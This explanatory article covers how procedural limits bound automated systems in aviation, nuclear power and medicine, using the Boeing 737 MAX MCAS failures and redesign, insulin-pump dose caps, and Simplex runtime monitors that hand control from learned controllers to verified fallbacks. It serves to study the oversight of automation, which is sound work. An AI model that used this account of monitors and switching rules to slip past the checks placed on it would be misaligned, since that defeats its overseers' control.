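# Limiting automated decision-makers by procedure in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

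## Scorers, controllers and the ways a person can be involved

Automated decision-makers are machines and programs that rate a case, choose an action or carry one out without a person directing each step. Autopilots fly airliners for most of a typical flight, protection systems shut down nuclear reactors without waiting for an operator, and hospital software rates scans and adjusts insulin doses. Because mistakes in these fields can kill, engineers and regulators use procedures to limit what the automation may do, require a person's agreement at certain points and allow a person to step in.

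An automated scorer turns data about a case into a number or category that a person or another system then acts on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, after which a radiologist or emergency doctor decides on treatment. An automated controller issues commands to a physical process, such as an autopilot moving an aircraft's control surfaces. A controller's error affects the process immediately, whereas a scorer's error does no harm until someone relies on the score. Some products feed a score directly into a command, and their scorers need the same caution as controllers.

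A procedural bound is a rule that people fix in advance, in software, hardware or working practice, to limit what an automated system may decide or do. Many bounds bring the process to a safe state, one that people can leave it in without harm. A miss is a failure to act when action was needed, and a false alarm is an action taken when none was needed. Final authority is the power to decide what happens when a person and a machine disagree.

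| Term | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scorer | Software that rates engine wear from sensor data | Software that sorts inspection signals from steam pipes into sound and flawed | A cancer risk score |
| Automated controller | Autopilot | Automatic control of the rods that regulate reactor power | The dosing algorithm in an insulin pump |
| Procedural bound | A software limit on how steeply the aircraft may bank | A pressure above which the reactor must shut down | A cap on the insulin a pump may give in an hour |
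| Safe state | Landed and stopped | Shut down and cooled | Pump back at a background rate that a clinician chose |
| Miss | No warning as the aircraft nears a hillside | No shutdown after a loss of coolant | A tumour that the software rates as low risk |
| False alarm | A terrain warning on a normal approach | A shutdown that a faulty sensor sets off | A healthy patient called back for tests |
| Final authority | The captain, who can disconnect the autopilot | The protection system, once a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown) has begun | The physician, who can reject a recommended treatment |

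The three fields differ most in their safe states. Operators can put a reactor into a safe state within seconds and keep it there as long as they keep cooling the fuel, which gives off heat even after shutdown. Stopping when in doubt is therefore a sensible rule for a reactor. It would be fatal for an aircraft in flight, which has no safe state and must be flown by someone or something until it lands, whatever fails. The insulin pump lies between them, since a patient can tolerate a fixed background rate for a while, but eating, exercise and illness change how much insulin the patient needs.

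Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. According to *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, a system that designers tune to avoid misses above all else will raise frequent false alarms, and users who hear too many of them ignore the alarms or turn them off. The rarer the condition, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 scans show a bleed, and a scorer catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the healthy ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real.

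### Gates and switches

People commonly, and loosely, describe a person's part in automated decision-making as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Computer scientists have applied "in the loop" both to an annotator who supplies labels each time a learning system requests them and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes replacing these spatial terms with a causal test of whether the process still produces a decision when the person is removed.

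A person is in the loop of a decision process when no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this a gate. A default run is the course events take when nobody outside the process interferes. A person is on the loop when every default run produces an output by itself, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override that output, or to change the process. This is a switch.

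A doctor who must sign a treatment plan before it can go ahead is a gate, however routine the signature has become. A supervisor who watches a running process and leaves it alone does not affect the result, but the watching still has value because the supervisor would have intervened to prevent a bad result. When the supervisor does step in, the result depends on them just as it would have depended on an approver. The two jobs can then feel alike to the people doing them, but they differ whenever the person does nothing, because an unsigned plan does not go ahead and a supervised process continues.

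Making a person a gate does little to guarantee a careful check. Someone who must click "approve" on every case can do so without looking, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, makes this more likely. Baum and Laux see the same weakness in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". On its wording, a perfunctory gate satisfies that rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a switch operated by a prepared person. They conclude that a good switch may protect people better than an empty gate. That is plausible, but it leaves open which design is better when both are done well.

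### Live, after the fact and in advance

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop involvement by when the person acts. In the form they call synchronous, a person watches operations and can intervene before an output takes effect. The review can be slow. If a hospital holds a day's results until someone has reviewed the batch, the supervision is still synchronous because the review comes before the results take effect.

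After-the-fact involvement, which they call asynchronous, means reading logs or auditing results once the decisions have taken effect. The reviewer can adjust parameters or order retraining, which helps later patients but not those already affected. In anticipatory involvement, someone sets constraints or limits of authority before the system runs, and nobody needs to be watching when a limit takes effect. An older description of supervision from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes much the same roles: people plan and program the automation, monitor it, intervene if necessary and learn from experience.

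Procedural bounds are a form of anticipatory involvement. A clinician who caps an insulin pump's hourly dose shapes every later decision the pump makes without taking part in any of them. A rule may also create one of the other roles. If a hospital requires a radiologist to sign every scan result before it goes out, writing the rule is anticipatory involvement, and the radiologist is a gate.

Baum and Laux count a constraint as human involvement only if people can revisit it during the system's life in light of how the system behaves. Otherwise, they count it as design. A dose cap that the clinic reviews every few months qualifies as human involvement, but a mechanical stop that nobody will ever change does not. Both are still procedural bounds, because both limit the machine in advance.

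Baum and Laux expect rules set in advance to remain workable when automation acts too fast, or at too large a scale, for a person to supervise it live, though they do not develop the argument at length. The drawback is that a rule covers an unforeseen situation only if its wording happens to include it, whereas a live supervisor can respond to the situation as it arises.

### The levels-of-automation scale

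Engineers had been grading the division of work between people and computers for decades before this. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people work underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Their report is the origin of a ten-level scale that later authors have reworded many times. In the FAA version it runs as follows, from least automation to most:

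1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It executes an action if the user approves.
6. It allows the user a limited time to veto, then executes.
7. It executes, then informs the user.
8. It executes, and informs the user only on request.
9. It executes, and informs the user only if the system determines that this is necessary.
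10. It acts autonomously, without human intervention.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They pointed out that a system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and implements an action, and that each stage can have its own level of automation. A scorer may automate analysis almost completely and leave the decision and the action to a doctor.

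Baum and Laux object that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs from the rest, although the numbering suggests ten even steps, because the machine stops needing the person's approval and instead acts unless the person objects. Let *a* be the probability that the person attends to the case and responds in time, and *q* the probability that an attentive person would agree with the machine. If an inattentive person does nothing, the action goes ahead with probability *aq* at level 5 and 1 − *a*(1 − *q*) at level 6. The difference is 1 − *a*, the probability that the person does not respond in time.

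If the person attends to 90% of requests (*a* = 0.9) and agrees with 80% of those (*q* = 0.8), the machine acts in 72% of cases under approval and 82% under veto. The two designs behave identically if the person always pays attention. If the person never does, the machine never acts under approval and always acts under veto. Whether silence should mean "no" or "yes" therefore depends on whether it is safer to wait or to act. An unanswered request for an optional drug causes a delay, but when a reactor is losing coolant, it means a necessary action is not taken. These results also assume that inattentive people don't respond. A person who instead approves everything by reflex makes level 5 worse than level 6, because the machine always acts and its actions carry a human signature.

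Regulators and professional bodies have drawn up shorter scales, which differ in where they let software act without a person's approval. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the code set US physicians use to report their services, and revised its classification of AI in May 2026. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* classes software that produces a risk score, index or category as "augmentative", so automated scorers usually belong there. "Autonomous" software has three levels. At level I, a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. At level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action. At level III, the software starts treatment, which continues unless a physician intervenes. "Autonomous" therefore includes software that needs a physician's approval to act as well as software that acts unless a physician stops it. According to the AMA's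 *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, there are 43 classified codes, including insulin dosing, up from one in 2021.

Slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outline a notional scale for nuclear plants. At level 2, a person vets and carries out the machine's recommendations, and at level 3, a person supervises the machine's own decisions. On the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's scale (EASA, 2026), the machine already decides and acts automatically under human oversight at level 2, and limited or no human intervention in real time is expected at level 3. The same level number therefore means different things on the two scales. A draft that EASA opened for comment in June (EASA, 2026) describes level 3 operations in which the user may be remote or absent. When nobody is there to supervise in real time, human involvement is limited to setting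 rules in advance and reviewing decisions later.

The FAA chapter also recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Nuclear protection systems and cockpit automation go well beyond level 4 in some of the most dangerous situations, usually because a person would be too slow. The recommendation makes better sense for decisions that leave time to think.

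### One vehicle, several roles

A whole machine rarely has a single level. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic by itself. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a live switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within a legal range, still has anticipatory influence over it. The same person holds all these roles within a few minutes, and the label "human in the loop" fits only the lane changes.

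Pilots and AI-based systems can divide control of an aircraft in the same way. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA describes a descent in which the system manages speed, through the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. A task can pass from one to the other but never belongs to both at once. EASA distinguishes the tasks the system holds at a given moment, which can change between climb and cruise, from the full set it could ever receive, which is fixed for level 2 systems. That fixed set is a procedural bound. For example, a system with authority over altitude might have access only to flaps and thrust.

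The answer also depends on what counts as part of the decision. A bank clerk who must sign every loan refusal is a gate for the refusal, but not for the credit score behind it. If the clerk always follows the score, the score in practice determines the outcome. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, which Baum and Laux cite, the Court of Justice of the European Union took the related view that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

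Combining roles also creates a problem, because a person who helps run a process is a poor independent check on it. Baum and Laux recommend adding overseers at a distance when nobody else on the spot can do the checking. Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, argue that oversight of AI systems often needs at least three layers, and give an example of each. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. At the systemic layer, a system designer watches for drift in a model over many tasks and eventually retrains it. At the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

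### Acting, stopping and answering

Talk of "human control" tends to merge three questions: who acts first, who can stop it, and who answers for it.

The default settles who acts first. At level 5 nothing happens until the person moves, and at level 6 the machine proceeds.

It is harder to establish who can stop the system, because a formal power to intervene may be useless in practice. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is necessary and have enough control to carry it out. An overseer also needs enough time. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, although their crews had cockpit switches to cut out the automatic trim. A person who can stop a machine may still lack final authority over it. For example, a pilot may be free to disconnect the autopilot but unable to exceed a limit in the flight-control software.

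Law and organisation determine who answers for the result, which cannbe inferred from either of the other answers. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. These questions belong together because people can be made responsible for preventing harm without being given the means to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues warn creates an illusion of human control. A supervisor with four seconds to veto an action that takes ten to understand is in that position. But it can be fair to hold someone responsible who cannot intervene in the moment. When a reactor trips, the protection system acts first and the operators cannot halt the trip midway. The company that holds the plant's licence still answers for the outcome, and can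 fairly do so because it had years to test the system and train its staff.

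## Limits on what a controller may do

The simplest procedural limit is a cap, a rule about which data a controller may act on, how large a command it may give and how often. Applying a cap takes no judgement, because software can compare a number with the limit and block whatever exceeds it. Choosing what to cap is harder. On the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers limited the size and speed of each automatic command but not the total effect of repeated commands, and two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

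### A modest command that could repeat

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, the new engines made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing restored the feel with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was active only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack rose past a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

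Pilots raise and lower the nose by using the control column to move the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabiliser. They adjust the stabiliser itself to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a constant pull on the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevator cannot make up for it, however hard the pilot pulls.

Each MCAS command was modest. According to the FAA's (2020) review of the changes that returned the MAX to service, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second and by at most 2.5 degrees per command. The longest command therefore lasted just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt or reverse a command with the trim switches on the control wheel, or disable MCAS with a pair of cutout switches.

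The danger came from the rules governing when and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. A false reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. When the pilots trimmed against MCAS, releasing the trim switch reset the software, which issued another nose-down command five seconds later if the sensor still read high. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, and the software did not limit the total movement.

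Each time the pilots trim back against MCAS, their correction re-arms it. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilots trim back only 2 degrees, the stabiliser is 5 degrees further out of position after ten rounds, even though no command has exceeded its limit.

### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right for the whole flight, according to the US accident investigator's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019). As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, went off. The two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew extended the flaps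 for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation, but not fully in the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after using the cutout switches. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, who recognised what was happening. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem, but one success with an extra pilot was weak evidence about ordinary crews of two.

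The FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying. Its analysts had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the procedure and react within 10 seconds, according to House committee chair Peter DeFazio in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The same analysis projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if Boeing did not fix the problem. Even if the 99% figure had been right, the procedure would have been a poor defence against a fault that one bad sensor could cause.

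On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. This crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. The switches could stop further MCAS commands, but the earlier ones had already moved the stabiliser out of position, and the switches also cut off the electric motor that could have moved it back. The crew then had to move it with a hand-turned wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains that this wheel becomes harder to turn as airspeed and the trim error increase. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, which suggest that the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed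 the nose down again.

### The four-second assumption

According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would readily recognise an unintended stabiliser movement, counter it with normal control movements and no exceptional skill, re-trim immediately and follow the procedure they had memorised. Boeing therefore rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". This rating determined how demanding the safety requirements were for every system that supported MCAS.

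Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but its engineers induced the stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, with no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. The accident crews had to work out which of several problems was urgent.

Pilots were expected to respond in four seconds, taking one to recognise the fault and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser moves 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these times. The three-second figure came from FAA guidance dating back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance told test pilots, who knew which fault was coming, how long to wait before recovering.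 Manufacturers had used this waiting time to predict how airline crews would behave. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

Boeing also had contrary evidence of its own. Fortune (2020), citing the House committee's findings, reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic. Six internal Boeing reports noted the result over several years, according to CBS News, but neither the FAA nor the airlines heard of it. After the test, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where its commands are largest. The chair of the Joint Authorities panel said that this change turned a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from seeing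 the consequences. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another, and thought that a fuller review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator.

### The redesign

Before the aircraft could return to service, the FAA required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing then changed each rule governing the stabiliser command.

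| What the rule governs | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One sensor could trigger a command | Software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they stay more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| Repetition | A new command could follow five seconds after each pilot trim input | One command per high-angle event |
| Total movement | Commands added up without limit | MCAS stops while the pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone |
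| Re-arming | The pilots released the trim switch | The measured angle falls well below the threshold |
| Computer faults | One very unlikely fault needed a timely response from the crew | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can block them |

The 5.5-degree tolerance is a compromise. The two sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage and never agree exactly, so a tighter limit would disable MCAS when nothing was wrong, while a looser one would accept bad data. On the accident flights, the sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees, far more than the tolerance allows. When the sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous output, which filters out small oscillations in a faulty signal. As an exception to the two-sensor rule, if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS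 continues with the other. If that one then fails too, MCAS can still give only a single command.

The new condition for starting an MCAS command might have prevented both accidents by itself. MCAS now acts only if the angle of attack rises past the threshold after the flaps are up. On both flights, the false reading was already high before the crew raised the flaps, so the new software would not have acted as long as the reading stayed above the threshold.

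MCAS now pauses when pilots trim against it. When they release the switch, it may resume, but only to apply the rest of the original 2.5 degrees. A second limit compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight. The FAA does not expect this limit ever to be reached, but it would still apply if the one-command rule failed.

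A limit on total stabiliser movement can make safety depend less on how quickly the pilots respond. Let *r* be the rate at which a faulty command moves the stabiliser, *T* the time before the crew responds, *U* the total movement the software allows, and *M* the largest displacement the pilots can counter with the column. When the crew responds, the stabiliser has moved by *rT* or *U*, whichever is smaller. If *U* is no larger than *M*, the crew can keep control however long the diagnosis takes. Otherwise, the aircraft is safe only if the crew responds within *M*/*r* seconds, so someone has to estimate how quickly crews will respond. The original MCAS had no effective *U* because it could repeat its commands. Even with a limit, the pilots still have to fly the aircraft. Because *M* varies with airspeed, Boeing had to set the limit to suit the operating conditions.

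The computer check was added after a wider safety review found a very unlikely computer fault that could also move the stabiliser. Each of the two flight control computers now calculates what the trim command should be. If the actual commands differ from a computer's calculation for a total of one second, that computer takes over trim and blocks the other. Airlines may no longer dispatch a MAX unless both computers are working. Boeing revised the software after a warning light came on in a test flight because the two computers were using slightly different input data.

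Disabling MCAS in response to bad data is safe only if the aircraft flies acceptably without it. The FAA's test pilots confirmed that they could continue and land safely after a complete failure of MCAS and the related speed trim system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had earlier judged that Boeing's original tests without speed trim covered too narrow a range of manoeuvres to justify letting crews fly without restrictions after losing that system. Boeing flew further turns during the panel's review, and these showed no unsafe behaviour.

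The new simulator tests also corrected the weakness of the old ones by having four airline crews fly realistic failures, including a 40-degree sensor error and a sensor vane that broke off during takeoff. Four crews are too few to show how slowly the slowest crews might respond. That would have been a serious gap in the original analysis, but it matters much less now that the design no longer relies on a quick response.

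### Four limits that work together

The MCAS case suggests a general form for caps on any controller. Some caps bind the person instead, such as flight-envelope protection and the dose limits on hospital infusion pumps, but a cap on automation should settle four things:

1. **Permitted inputs.** The controller may act only on data that pass a check, such as agreement between two sensors to within a stated tolerance.
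2. **Permitted size and rate.** No single command may exceed a set amount or change the process faster than a set speed.
3. **Permitted total.** The combined effect of all commands, measured from a fixed reference point, must stay within what a person or another system can still counter.
4. **A condition for re-arming.** After acting, the controller may act again only when the situation that justified the first command has ended.

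The original MCAS had the second limit but lacked effective versions of the others. Size and rate are the easiest limits to think of, since an engineer can read them off a single command. Setting a limit on the total requires analysing the whole aircraft, because the total depends on the history of the process and on how the rest of the machine behaves. The MAX also showed that an operator's attempt to stop the controller must never re-arm it.

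### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system needs the same limits, but the process it controls is slower and harder to reverse. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little for too long leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The system has a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that calculates doses and a pump that delivers them.

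US regulators class automated insulin systems as physiologic closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment to control it. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers these systems as well as anaesthesia machines, ventilators and devices that control blood pressure. Its recommendations are not binding, and it leaves manufacturers to set limits, such as a maximum infusion rate, that suit the device and match the drug's labelling.

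The FDA advises manufacturers to consider upper and lower limits on what the device delivers, and limits on how fast delivery changes and on the total over time. The total should include what the device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. For insulin, the limit on the total is the most important, because a dose takes time to work and keeps working for hours. Suppose a patient needs 2 units to bring down a high reading, the algorithm may give 0.5 units every five minutes, and an hour passes before the first dose shows on the sensor. An algorithm that used only the current reading would give twelve doses, or 6 units, before the sensor showed any effect. Each dose would be within its cap, just as each MCAS command was. If the designers also cap insulin that has yet to act at 2 units, delivery stops after the fourth dose.

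Low-glucose suspension stops an insulin pump when the glucose reading falls below a set level or, in predictive versions, when the algorithm forecasts that it soon will. Unlike a stabiliser movement, which pilots can reverse, insulin already delivered cannot be taken back. It goes on lowering glucose after the pump stops, so the patient may still need to eat sugar. Predictive versions help by stopping delivery earlier, though they will also sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Suspension itself needs a limit, because a pump that stays off too long exposes the patient to ketoacidosis. The FDA makes a similar point about lower limits, using the example of a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas, which should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its share of ordinary air.

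When the sensor fails, the algorithm has no readings to act on. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and continues at a preset level without feedback. On an insulin pump, the preset level is the background rate, though the patient can also switch to manual mode and decide on each dose. Neither option is always safe. If the sensor drops out just after a large correction dose, even the usual background rate adds to insulin that is still acting. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show the user how much drug it has given, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem.

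It also recommends that when a fallback needs the user to respond, manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and verify that users can do what the fallback requires. This is weaker than the FAA's requirement, because safety still depends on a timely response. The difference is reasonable if the preset rate is safe for long enough. But the user of an insulin pump may be asleep, so a fallback that was safe for only a few minutes would repeat Boeing's mistake.

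When an automated insulin device returns to automatic mode after an outage, its algorithm has no record of insulin the patient injected by hand. If the patient injected 4 units and the algorithm restarted its count at zero, it could give a full correction on top of them. The FDA advises that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime so that the limits still hold, but this protects the patient only if the entry is accurate.

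### When every command is within its limits

Caps limit how much harm a wrong command can do, but they don't prevent wrong commands. If both sensors on a redesigned MAX read too high by similar amounts, their readings will agree, and MCAS can push the nose down once, unnecessarily, by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots can counter that, but an insulin dose is harder to correct. Someone who enters a meal into the pump and then doesn't eat it, or who goes for a run soon after a correction dose, can receive a dose that is within every cap and still dangerously large.

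A cap low enough to make every mistaken insulin dose harmless would also block the insulin that a large meal requires, because the same dose may be right in one situation and wrong in another. Designers have to set the cap high enough for legitimate needs, so some harmful doses will fall below it. If a device has been delivering at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target, something is probably wrong with the device, the sensor or the patient, and the FDA recommends that the device alert the user.

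A controller can also hide a problem while staying well within its limits. The FDA warns that automatic changes in treatment may hold a patient's readings steady while the patient gets worse. Suppose a device raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug a little every few minutes as a patient bleeds internally. The pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm does not sound. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would have noticed the rising dose. The FDA's remedy is to display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, but this works only if someone looks at the trend.

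Boeing's design criteria for MCAS stated that "MCAS shall not interfere with dive recovery", but it did so on both fatal flights, according to DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation. Limits on degrees, rates or repetitions cannot fully express this requirement, because a nose-down movement that helps near a stall is dangerous when the aircraft is already diving. Enforcing the requirement also takes a check on what the aircraft is doing.

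## Monitors that hand control to a simpler system

A cap compares a command with a fixed number. A runtime monitor also checks what the process is doing, such as how fast an aircraft is descending, and can switch control from the main controller to a simpler fallback that engineers can verify more thoroughly. This approach, called runtime assurance, lets engineers use a controller they cannot prove safe, as long as they can show that the monitor will switch controllers early enough and that the fallback will work.

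The approach appeals most to people who build learned controllers, which are trained neural networks instead of equations written by an engineer. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that in commercial aviation a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. The testing would have to start again each time the network was retrained. Under runtime assurance, engineers focus on proving the monitor and the fallback, and they don't have to repeat the proof when the main controller changes.

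### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. Sensors measure the state of the process.
2. The high-performance controller proposes a command. Nobody has proved that its commands are safe.
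3. The monitor predicts where the process could be by the next check if the command goes ahead.
4. If the fallback could still keep the process safe from there, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.
5. Once the process is well clear of danger, the monitor may return control to the high-performance controller.

The fallback is easy to verify because it does not have to do the job well. It may do nothing more than brake, close a valve or level the wings. The monitor also does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, so that controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a person.

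The switching rule in steps 3 and 4 depends on the difference between being safe now and being able to stay safe. The safe set contains every state in which nothing has yet gone wrong. The recoverable set is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the process inside the safe set from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the first the "constraint set" and the second the "safe set".) In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the recoverable set because no brakes could stop it in time.

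Let *h*(*x*) be a number that is zero or more whenever state *x* is safe, such as the distance to the wall. Let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be the state *t* seconds after the fallback takes over at *x*. The recoverable set *R* contains every *x* for which *h*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) ≥ 0 at all later times. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the next step could take the process out of *R*.

If the process starts in *R*, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely. At each check, either every state the main controller could reach by the next check lies in *R*, or the fallback takes over while the process is still in *R*, where by definition the fallback can keep it safe. The argument assumes nothing about the main controller, so it holds however badly that controller behaves. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a version of this result that requires that the check never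 approve an unsafe action, that a safe action exist in every state the system may enter, that the system start in such a state, and that the safety software operate in the conditions its designers assumed.

Working out *R* in advance is very hard for a machine whose state has many variables. A monitor can instead simulate the fallback afresh at each check. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a score for this:

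*h*<sub>R</sub>(*x*) = min{ *h*<sub>b</sub>(*φ*(*T*, *x*)), the smallest *h*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) for *t* from 0 to *T* }

The first term, *h*<sub>b</sub>, is zero or more if the simulated process ends in a small region where engineers already know the fallback can hold it, such as a car standing still. The second term is the closest the process comes to danger during the next *T* seconds. If the score is zero or more, the present state is recoverable. The test may wrongly reject states from which recovery would take longer than *T* seconds, but this errs on the side of caution.

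### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a learned controller operates the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 10 m. The level can rise by up to 0.2 m per second, and the fallback closes the valve, which takes 4 seconds.

If water keeps entering at the full rate while the valve closes, the level rises another 0.8 m, so the highest recoverable level is 9.2 m. Between 9.2 m and 10 m, nothing has spilled yet, but closing the valve may no longer prevent a spill.

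The monitor has to switch at an even lower level because it checks only once a second, during which the water can rise 0.2 m, and the sensor may read 0.1 m too low. It must therefore switch when the reading reaches 10 − 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 8.9 m. In the worst case, one reading is just under 8.9 m when the true level is just under 9.0 m. By the next check, the water is just under 9.2 m. The valve then starts to close, and the water stops rising just under 10 m.

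The main controller could use more of the tank if the switch to the fallback came at a higher level, and a faster valve would raise that level more than more frequent checks would. Checking ten times a second would raise the switching point only to 9.08 m, whereas a valve that closed in 2 seconds would raise it to 9.3 m.

The monitor could also wait longer if water were entering slowly. At a steady 0.05 m per second, 9.65 m would be low enough. But the learned controller might open the valve fully just after the check, so the monitor could rely on the slower rate only if it also blocked commands to open the valve further. Otherwise, it has to allow for the fastest inflow the controller could cause before the next check.

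### Experiments with learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put neural controllers under Simplex monitors on a Furuta pendulum (a pole that a motor keeps upright by swinging an arm beneath it) and a small rover with a camera and a laser range finder. The neural network ran under Linux in one partition of a chip, while the monitor and fallback controller ran in another. Software that isolates the partitions protected the fallback from crashes and cyberattacks on the network's side. The monitor could also switch to the fallback if the network's output came too late.

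Nesti and colleagues estimated the pendulum's recoverable set with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest at the balance point and keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If the function starts below a certain value, the fallback will bring the pole upright. They had no equations covering every danger to the rover, so they used an envelope of limits, such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The fallback dealt with the networks' unsafe behaviour on both machines. The pendulum result has the firmer theory behind it, but they acknowledge that a pendulum does not need a neural controller.

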